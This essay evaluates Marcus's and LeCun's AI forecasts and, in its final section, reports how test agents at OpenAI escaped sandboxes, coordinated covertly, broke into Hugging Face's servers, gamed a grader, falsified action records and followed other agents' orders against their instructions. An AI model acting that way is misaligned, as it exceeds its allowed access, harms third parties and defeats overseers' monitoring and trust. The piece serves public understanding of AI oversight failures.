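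OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. In *GPT-5 hot take*, Marcus wrote that it was "not the huge leap forward people long expected". Many users agreed, and thousands signed a petition to get an older model back. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport judged GPT-5 slightly better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others. Marcus spent about an hour with it. It answered several of his first questions correctly but did badly when he tried images. Other people showed him that it still did not follow the rules of chess consistently.

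Marcus's mistakes about GPT-5 came from expecting too much. He had guaranteed that it would blow people's minds and "totally eclipse GPT-4". In *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, he admitted that his biggest mistake was thinking OpenAI would save the name for something remarkable.

The more pessimistic predictions came true, but they were so vague that they could hardly have failed. A few embarrassing screenshots are enough to confirm a prediction that a model will make "a significant number" of silly errors, because it gives no rate. The blogger Scott Alexander ran into this problem in 2022, when he pointed out in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* that later models had quickly fixed most of the errors on Marcus's lists. Marcus granted that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone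 away. Both claims can be true, and a list of examples isn't enough to settle the disagreement. That would take an error rate measured on new questions, like the one the Princeton group later reported for agents.

The prediction about connecting GPT-5 to other software has more content, and it has held up worst. Nearly all that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does is connect a model to other software. It turns a person's request into commands that read files, change them and run programs. By May 2026 Marcus himself called it "a real advance". His prediction is not plainly false, because it included the word "reliably", but he had not expected such agents to become so useful.

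Marcus also grades his own predictions fairly generously. At the end of 2025, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for that year as correct. Some were very safe, such as that copyright lawsuits would continue, but others contradicted prominent people. Elon Musk had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against him, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*. No such AI had appeared by that date.

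In his review of 2024, Marcus also acknowledged that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large sum. He wrote that the effects of AI misinformation had so far been smaller than he feared.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus's most careful forecast is a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus owes $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage owes $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

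Brundage staked $20,000 to win $2,000, a bet that breaks even only if he wins ten times out of eleven, so on ordinary betting logic he was at least 91% sure he would win. Marcus's acceptance is little evidence of his own confidence, because these odds gave him reason to bet even if he thought he would probably lose. Both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result affects only the choice of charity.

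The rules are meant to prevent arguments about technicalities. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A task counts as done if AI could do it at a modest cost, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. They excluded physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on robotics. Judges whom both men accept will decide the result, which may take months.

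| Task, in short | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Marcus still used this in May 2026 as an example of an unproven ability |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel, going beyond the literal text | Probably the easiest of the ten; the judges will have to decide what counts as reliable |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Well within reach as writing; hallucination is the obstacle |
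| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Strong results on small puzzle games, which are much simpler than most video games |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Software can look up each citation, which makes this easier than task 3 |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Agents write long programs; "reliably" and "bug-free" are the hard parts |
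| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books | No generally accepted example |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No generally accepted example |
| 9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | No generally accepted example with little or no human involvement |
| 10. Turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Fast progress; the suggested test demands success on 20 papers out of 20 |

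Brundage needs AI to complete at least eight of the ten tasks. Tasks 7, 8 and 9 require work at the level of the best people alive, so even if AI managed the other seven, he would still need one of these. A reader commenting on the announcement said that these three tasks came close to superintelligence and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. Brundage and Marcus had agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but Brundage could lose the bet even if a system could do everything an ordinary educated adult does at a desk.

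Forecasters have favored Marcus from the start. In January 2025 Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance, based on 54 forecasters, and an October 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* gave him 85.5%. Both figures predate the models that did best in 2026. The same forecasters expected AI to manage several of the tasks eventually, giving it a 99% chance of reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance of handling the mathematical proofs.

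Marcus wrote at the end of 2025 that no system had done more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". The count could be anywhere from none to four depending on the judges, since nearly every task contains a word like "reliably" or "engaging". Progress on task 4 has been quick. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon, or something equally hard, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training.

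### Time horizons and reliability

Most of the tasks in the bet ask for reliable work, and the best-known graph of AI progress measures something else. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, nearly all of them in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR can fit a curve to the results:

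chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its horizon at 80% success was only about 3 hours.

Those two figures imply that b is about 0.83. If the curve kept the same shape beyond them, Mythos would succeed 95% of the time on tasks of about 27 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of less than 4 minutes. These task lengths are extrapolations, and the true ones could be quite different. But they suggest that a system that can sometimes do two days' work is far from one that a company could leave alone for an hour.

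The graph alarmed many people online. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" it, because METR had few tasks left that were long enough to test the model. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks were too easy only if succeeding half the time was enough, and that there was plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. He also objected that the tasks were all software jobs of a day or two, whereas an engineer may oversee a project for months. People were also wrong, he argued, to assume that the doubling would never stop. He called this the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after the mistake of assuming that a baby who doubles its weight in four months will keep doing so until college.

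*The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether hours of human work can put tasks that are difficult in different ways on one scale, such as digging a canal across Mexico by hand, factoring an enormous number, and persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine. METR had foreseen part of this problem. It rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" that make real work harder than a test, and it repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems, where it found a similar exponential trend with an even shorter doubling time. That makes the trend in programming more credible, but it can't show that the same trend holds for diplomacy.

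Marcus's point about reliability is sound, but he went too far when he wrote that a graph at 50% does not address reliable performance "at all". On METR's curve, reliability rises with the 50% horizon. If that horizon doubles while b stays at 0.83, success on a 3-hour task rises from 80% to about 88%, and after three doublings it reaches 96%. Marcus himself says that the 80% graph has the same general shape as the 50% one, only much lower. So if the trend continues, reliability on a task of fixed length will improve too, though high reliability will always come later than 50% success.

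The curve also doesn't measure consistency. A 50% success rate could mean that a model always completes half the tasks and always fails the rest, or that it completes every task half the time. The Princeton group found that consistency has hardly improved, which suggests that real agents too often behave in the second way.

Marcus ended by guessing that Mythos would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work. A low score would support his view that skill at software had not yet spread to most other jobs. It would not contradict METR's results, because the two tests sample different kinds of work.

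### Tools and symbols

Marcus also has an explanation for the progress he did not predict. In the same essay he wrote that much of the recent advance probably came from adding symbolic tools to the models, which he called a vindication of neurosymbolic AI. He meant code interpreters, which run programs the model writes; software that verifies the model's answers; and harnesses, the ordinary programs around a model that carry out its requests and decide what information it receives. In November 2026 he told the Spanish broadcaster Gustavo Entrala that all the companies now worked this way but none wanted to admit it, partly out of pride and partly because a simple story attracts more money.

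On 31 March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly published the code of one of these harnesses, Claude Code, which ran to more than 500,000 lines in about 1,900 files. Researchers at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and University College London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus cited Claude Code as an example of quiet borrowing from symbolic AI.

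The number of lines is weak evidence of where the ability comes from. The same half million lines wrapped around GPT-3 would probably not have produced a good programmer. The columnist at Infobae, who builds such systems for companies, also notes that the symbolic programs of the 1980s contained a specialist's knowledge, written out as rules. In a modern harness, by contrast, the model supplies the knowledge of the subject, and the rules handle permissions, tools and memory.

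The best public evidence on this question comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test by the nonprofit ARC Prize that puts a model into small, unfamiliar turn-based video games without instructions. The model has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how OpenAI's newest model did in September 2026 with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is minimal and the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for keeping earlier reasoning and compressing long histories.

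The 37-point gap supports Marcus's claim that the software around a model matters a lot. But the second harness improved Astra's memory without giving it rules for reasoning about the games. Astra's 62.7% was already a record under the minimal setup, and most of that score has to come from the model.

Astra's methods in the games are more interesting for the old dispute. In its notes, it invented a compact notation, writing a sequence of moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", for example, and used it to keep track of objects, rules and plans. ARC Prize describes the result as a symbolic world model. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. When ARC Prize's researchers let it run code in a third setup, it wrote its own search programs and planners for each game.

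Marcus found this "extraordinarily vindicating", according to *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum post by gleem that quotes his first reaction. He also called Astra impressive and probably a genuine advance. He can fairly claim credit for insisting that symbols are useful. But nobody at ARC Prize gave Astra this notation, which it appears to have come up with during play. That favors the view Browning and LeCun argued for in 2022, that a network might learn to manipulate symbols without programmers building the ability in. Marcus had thought this possible but unlikely.

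The main idea in Marcus's explanation came from his earlier predictions, so it was not an excuse made up afterward. At Christmas 2022 he predicted that within a decade, "maybe much less", the focus of AI would move from pure scaling to integrating language models with many other techniques. In January 2025 he predicted, with medium confidence, that neurosymbolic AI would become much more prominent. But he later stretched the definition of neurosymbolic AI. The trustworthy systems he described in 2022 would have more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning. If any program that runs the code a model writes and saves its notes now counts as neurosymbolic, almost every commercial AI product confirms his prediction, and the prediction is no longer very informative.

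ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life.

### LeCun's table and the question of planning

LeCun's clearest failed prediction was that even a future "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He argued on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that no text explained this, because everyone finds it too obvious to write down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 could easily reason about such things a year after the podcast.

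LeCun seems to have wrongly assumed that a model can learn a fact only if a text states it. People often write about trays, spilled drinks and luggage on carts, and a network that gets better at predicting such sentences can pick up what they have in common. His broader claim, that nobody can learn everything about the physical world from text, may still be right, because answering a question about a table correctly doesn't show that a model could steer a robot's hand around one.

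His claim that LLMs cannot plan is harder to grade because it depends on what counts as an LLM. He made the claim to the Senate in 2023 and repeated it to *The New York Times* in January 2026, in an interview relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. He said that current systems could not plan their actions and that their errors accumulated on complex tasks. Rayan Krishnan, who runs the evaluation company Vals AI, answered that the models do make mistakes but can now try many options before settling on an answer.

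The results of 2026 support Krishnan, at least for software and games. METR's longer tasks take skilled people many hours, and a model could hardly finish one without some kind of plan. Planning is also one of the four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 also carried out a long series of steps. LeCun could appeal to his distinction between pure LLMs and systems that search through options, but his claim would then no longer cover these agents.

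In October 2026 LeCun narrowed his doubts. He said at a meeting in Seoul that current AI only reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He still thought AI needed a new kind of system that understood its surroundings and could predict what would happen next.

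It is reasonable to treat mathematics and programming as special because a computer can grade a model's attempts in both. LeCun wrote in his 2022 paper that text is easier to predict than video, but he did not conclude from this that LLMs would come to excel in either field. Antena 3's account of his January interview includes no exception for them, although defenders of LLMs had named both fields in the same article. Marcus has the better record on this point because he suggested in January 2025 that progress would be uneven in roughly this way.

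The exception is also a large one. A system that is good at software can act on whatever software controls.

### AMI Labs

LeCun's forecast about the successors to LLMs is still open, and he has since committed his career to it. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, while still Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use the current kind of LLM as the central component of an AI system.

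Meta soon moved the other way. Outside researchers criticized its Llama 4 models that year and accused the company of exaggerating what they could do. Mark Zuckerberg responded by spending billions on a new laboratory devoted to "superintelligence", under Alexandr Wang. LeCun left Meta six months after the laboratory opened, and in January 2026 he called Wang "inexperienced". Semafor agreed with LeCun that bigger LLMs would not become superintelligent, but thought he had overlooked that every large technology company now had a commercial need for good LLMs, whether or not they led to anything more advanced.

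LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build planning systems of the kind he proposed in 2022. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he was still arguing against LLMs at the RAISE conference in July. Louis Castricato also changed direction. He had studied language models for more than seven years when he began to feel that he was reaching a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

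Outsiders know little about what AMI Labs has built. TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that world-model companies were secretive, and ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an automated summary of the article, names AMI Labs as the leading example. This is awkward for LeCun, who in January had called the retreat from open research in the United States a "disaster" and said that the whole field advances faster when everyone is open.

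The published work on JEPA, his alternative to predicting every pixel or word, is promising but small in scale. In March 2026 researchers released LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that learns from images and actions how its surroundings change. They used it to plan in Push-T, a simple task of pushing a block into position. That summer Bai (2026), a programmer, rebuilt it from scratch and trained it on the video game Super Mario Bros. In *LeMario*, he found that his version predicted the game well five steps ahead and could move Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby target. When he put the target farther into the level, Mario could not reliably get over the first big obstacle. Bai concluded that his model had learned to predict the game without learning how to make progress through it.

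One programmer's version is weak evidence against the design, and a better-trained model might do more. LeCun's 2022 design also relies on a stack of JEPAs for long-range plans, and Bai's model had only one level. But LeCun says LLMs can't handle distant goals, so his own method will have to handle them before it can replace LLMs.

A preprint from November 2026 by Randall Balestriero of Brown University, Kerda Varaku and LeCun addresses another weakness of JEPAs, which tend to predict the average of what might happen. That average is of little use when something hidden makes the present case unusual. Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* explains the remedy with a boat crossing a river. The model predicts where the boat will land if it steers left, but the boat lands two meters further downstream than predicted. The system attributes the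 difference to an unobserved current. To work out where the boat would have landed if it had steered right, it adds the same two meters to the model's prediction for steering right.

This works only over short periods, for a reason that the mathematics makes clear. If t is the time that passes, the boat's movement is roughly

a·t + c·t + k·t²

where a is the effect of steering, c is the effect of the current and k measures how much each changes the other. When t is 0.1, t² is only 0.01, so the system can ignore the last term and simply add the first two. When t is 10, t² is 100 and the shortcut may fail badly. The authors needed only a small addition to existing image-recognition networks, which makes the method cheap to try, but it does not solve the problem of distant goals that Bai ran into.

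AMI Labs also has competitors with a different idea of what a world model should be. On 11 November MBZUAI released PAN 2, which takes a scene and a written description of an action and produces a video of what might happen next. Like a JEPA, it predicts changes in an internal representation, but it then turns the prediction into images so that people can compare it with reality, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). LeCun's design deliberately omits that last step. Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argued at a machine-learning conference in July that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over world models that generate images, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. MBZUAI has published PAN 2's weights and code, so anyone can test the model.

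Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who shares LeCun's doubts about LLMs, told *The New York Times* in January that LeCun's newer methods remained unproven. LeCun's forecast at Davos implies that these methods, or something like them, will begin to displace LLMs between January 2028 and January 2030.

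## July to December 2026: agents that broke out of tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI had not told them to, and needed more than a week to work out that its own agents were responsible. LeCun said the agents did what people had asked them to do, and Marcus similarly said they did what people had programmed them to do. But the two men still disagreed about how much the incident mattered and what governments should do about it.

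### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software. In each task, an agent had to use a known weakness in a practice program to obtain a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products to learn what they could do. It put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and did not mean to let the agents reach the internet or one another. About 95% of the agents later involved in the incident were copies of a research model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a prototype that the company did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

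Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the company's own investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

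The trouble had begun during training on 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents in a system that OpenAI used to supply them with software. Agents later reached the internet through the same system, and by 4 July they had overloaded it so badly that it stopped working. OpenAI's security staff repaired and rebuilt it, which also erased the agents' messages. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders of the July repair did not realize that the agents were communicating. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had found a new way to leave each other messages.

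OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them joined a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided up the work, and a single agent issued about a tenth of the assignments made while it was active. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to get into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. They obtained some private data and the credentials for several internal systems.

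Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the others on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later, without knowing who was behind it. Meanwhile, agents kept attacking OpenAI's own research network until 19 July, when a security alert led staff to begin shutting down the tests. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

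### What the agents were after

Early reports suggested that the agents had been trying to get the answers to the test. On 29 July Fortune (2026) reported that they might not have considered their work cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while working out what it could do.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how they would be graded. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automated grader would check how they got the flag and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. For many tasks, that weakness was no use. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model,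 and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents therefore looked for ways to fool the grader.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. An agent could have submitted its flag at the start and received full marks, so the attack gained it nothing. The agents found unknown flaws in two companies' software, but they also spent days studying a check that did not exist. Marcus had predicted roughly this mixture of skill and foolishness in LLMs, though the agents were more skilled than he had expected.

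We know what the agents "wanted" only from the reasoning they wrote out before they acted, and words like "wanted" can mislead. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) criticized a podcaster whose viral summary described "secret AI civilizations" rising and falling inside OpenAI. Marcus cited Anil Seth, a consciousness researcher, who objected to the language but agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies needed much better sandboxes. The objection is fair, but the agents did break into the servers, however we describe their reasons.

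Problems with the evidence are another, more practical reason for caution about motives. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 20% of the agents they studied had shown an interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% had done so in small tests. The investigators found no sign that any agent did this to deceive people rather than the imagined grader.

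### LeCun blames the sandboxes

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview published on 1 October, reports that LeCun had no concerns about the recent AI incidents either and called them "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI laboratories lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

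OpenAI's own account supports much of this. The company had software that monitors the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but had not turned it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents taking ExploitGym could be over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and control software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. These are familiar management and engineering failures, and preventing them does not require a theory of what machines want.

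"Horribly designed" is still too simple a description. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody there knew about. The repair in early July also held for less than a day. Engineers can build stronger sandboxes, but they now have to find the flaws before the agents do. A hundredfold reduction would not have removed the problem either. It would have left seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent alone discovered the first way into Hugging Face's servers. This is a crude estimate, because seven agents would also have had fewer discoveries to share.

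LeCun had argued that LLMs were too weak to be dangerous on a large scale, partly because their errors accumulate over many steps. That does less to limit an attack than it does to limit useful work. Suppose that each agent has only a 0.5% chance of finding a way in. Among 700 independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995^700 ≈ 97%

The 0.5% is invented, and real agents are not independent. Copies of one model may fail in the same way, which lowers the chance that any of them succeeds. But once one agent on the message board succeeded, it could give its method to all the others. An employer needs agents that succeed nearly every time, whereas a group of attackers may need only one success.

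### Marcus blames the company

Marcus's first response, in July, was more relaxed than his later ones. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test, so the result was something like an upper bound on how bad things could be. He agreed with a software engineer that the company's report read like marketing. He was somewhat reassured that the system had not invented a goal of its own and was "just trying to cheat on a test". But he called the incident a wake-up call and wanted the industry to slow down or pause. He expected more incidents like it because people had found ways around every safeguard built so far.

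He was unsure what it meant for open models, which LeCun has defended for years. Open-weight models from China had helped Hugging Face respond to the attack, but attackers could use similar models and strip out the safeguards. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. In 2023 LeCun signed a statement arguing that public access makes models safer. If OpenAI is right, that argument will have to apply to models that can break into a company by themselves.

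On 29 September *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The employees said the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, called this "exactly the nightmare" he had been warning about for three years, in which a greedy company makes a bad choice and the government does nothing. He wanted OpenAI's management replaced and its board held liable if it did not act.

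Marcus deserves some credit for his warnings. In 2023 he told senators that agents would have security consequences that were hard to predict, and he warned of irresponsible companies working without adequate regulation. But the incident fits less well with his argument about "mediocre AI" in wide use, because most of the attacking agents were copies of a model that had no customers.

The incident also complicates Marcus's premise that power matters more than intelligence. The agents gained power over Hugging Face's servers through their skill at finding software flaws, without anyone granting it to them. A medical chatbot's power is largely separate from its ability, so a company can limit its power however capable it becomes. But an agent that can break into other systems gains power as its ability grows. Someone who doubts what such agents can do therefore has some reason to worry less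 about them, and Marcus has to take progress in hacking more seriously than his 2023 argument required.

### Were the agents doing what they were asked?

LeCun's claim is false if "asked" refers to the instructions, which limited the agents to the specified weakness and included a warning that they would fail if they used another method. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task and unethical, then joined in because they thought it would help the others. Of 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, over 90% quickly took part. A few left after writing that the attack was wrong, which shows that the instructions were clear enough for an agent to follow.

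Marcus's word, "programmed", is closer to what happened, if it means "trained". OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced them. The agents did what had earned rewards. But no programmer intended this, and OpenAI discovered it only by reviewing the records after the attack.

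Some agents also followed orders from other agents. One paused after writing that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. OpenAI had trained its models to work together on some tasks, and believes that the habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone.

In the interpretation most favorable to LeCun, OpenAI asked its agents for a high score and had trained them to get one by almost any means. That is a poor reason to have no concerns, because LeCun plans to build machines that pursue only the goals people give them, and OpenAI did not know what goals it had given its agents until they acted on them. He could reply that this is why he wants to replace LLMs with objective-driven machines, whose built-in rules could forbid entering other people's computers. But nobody has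 built such a machine that can do this work, and companies are meanwhile running thousands of LLM agents.

The records also provide some evidence on Stuart Russell's claim, in his 2019 exchange with LeCun, that machines with ordinary goals would have reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The agents did seek resources. OpenAI reports that some stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Neither report suggests that the agents wanted to dominate anyone, which is consistent with LeCun's view, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on their wanting to.

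The evidence suggests, however, that the agents did not value survival for its own sake. Some agreed to experiments that could end their runs so that others could learn about the grader. One hesitated to give up its remaining time but then went ahead. Most sacrificed little, because they were almost out of time or had concluded that they could no longer succeed at their own task. Their written goal was to get agents past the test, and staying switched on mattered only as far as it helped with that.

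### A fault and a warning

Everyone who called the incident preventable was probably right, but that is not reassuring. OpenAI failed to prevent it even though it already owned monitors that could have done so and employees had raised the problem. If many laboratories understand security as poorly as LeCun says, that is a reason for outsiders to check their work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also blamed OpenAI's management, according to Forlini, so critics and defenders of regulation agree that people were at fault.

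OpenAI's response fits LeCun's expectation that engineers will make AI safe by learning from mistakes, as they did with aircraft. The company delayed training runs and made monitoring compulsory for its more powerful models during tests and training that involve tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The damage was limited enough for the company to study it and change its practices.

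OpenAI was slow to notice that anything was wrong. The alert that exposed the agents came 68 days after their first note. OpenAI could have found out on 5 July, but it repaired the broken system without understanding what had broken it. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. It has an interest in making its models sound powerful, as Marcus noted in July, but it also had reason to play down its own negligence, which its report describes in detail.

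Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful under different circumstances, so the attack on Hugging Face does not show whether the agents would have attacked a hospital.

### A pause but not a ban

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a widely read summary on X, it would pause AI development in the United States, ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, and punish violators with 20 years in prison. Marcus opposed the act the same day. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the country might need a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, and certainly needed an AI agency, but that a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI was too broad and would guarantee that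 the United States fell behind.

He also thought the bill was naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people, which would leave room for authoritarians to exploit the rules. And he thought it paid too much attention to hypothetical dangers, such as machines that plan to disempower humanity, and too little to present ones. He has spent years arguing over benchmarks, and his point about measurement is a good one. GPT-6 Astra, for example, beats most people at the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as matching human cognitive performance.

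Marcus recommended wording by Anthony Aguirre instead of the ban. Under it, companies could keep building narrow tools and systems well below the most advanced ones. They could develop more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had enough control over them. Marcus liked this because it gave companies a standard to meet, whereas only Congress could undo a permanent ban.

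The difference may be small at first. If neural networks are as unpredictable as Marcus believes, no developer of large models could give high assurance today. The authority would then have to refuse every application until somebody solved the problem. His worry about falling behind would also apply to an American pause of several years, unless other countries joined it. In a post on X, Sanders had called for a global pause, and Marcus said he had no quarrel with that post.

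Aguirre's test is much stricter than the review Marcus proposed to the Senate in 2023 because it comes before development, not just before wide release. Marcus did not comment on the change, but the July incident is a good argument for testing before development, because most of the agents were copies of a model that a pre-release review would not have covered.

### Liability

Later in September, several opponents of regulation said that courts could do the work of regulators. The investor Joe Lonsdale argued in an interview that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause and that new regulation was unnecessary. David Sacks, another investor, shared the interview on X. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agreed that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but replied that aviation has both liability and regulation, and needs both.

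Marcus had already had this argument with Josh Hawley in the Senate in May 2023. Hawley suggested letting anyone harmed by AI sue its maker, and said industries usually end up controlling the agencies that supervise them. Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that the law had gaps. For example, he said, nobody knew which laws would apply if a foreign actor produced billions of pieces of misinformation. Marcus wrote that by September 2026 Hawley supported both liability and regulation.

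The Hugging Face attack is about as easy a liability case as there could be, with an identifiable victim, detailed records, and a company that admitted responsibility. Marcus expected the warnings that executives ignored to be the first exhibit in any lawsuit and to lead to high damages. But OpenAI almost certainly knew in July that it was not allowed to break into another company's servers, and the prospect of being sued did not make it turn on its monitors. A clearer law with larger penalties might have worked better, but only by making executives fear an accident they did not expect.

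### The White House accord and the New York hearing

On 29 September President Trump met technology executives and signed an AI safety agreement with them, known as the White House accord. It lists voluntary steps for the companies, and KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) describes the result as largely letting them police themselves. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax". In a television interview that evening, Marcus said self-regulation was "not enough" (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). On 5 October he went further, predicting on Fox Business that AI would lead to deaths (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

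The events of the summer support his view of self-regulation, though OpenAI did eventually restrain itself. It gave up a lot by keeping its largest planned training run on hold, but only after its agents had attacked another company. Before that, OpenAI had put its release schedule ahead of the concerns of its own people who wanted more caution.

Also on 5 October, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September with a public warning, told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its present course. Marcus had already said that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon. But Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes a passage in which he found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the laboratories plausible and disconcerting.

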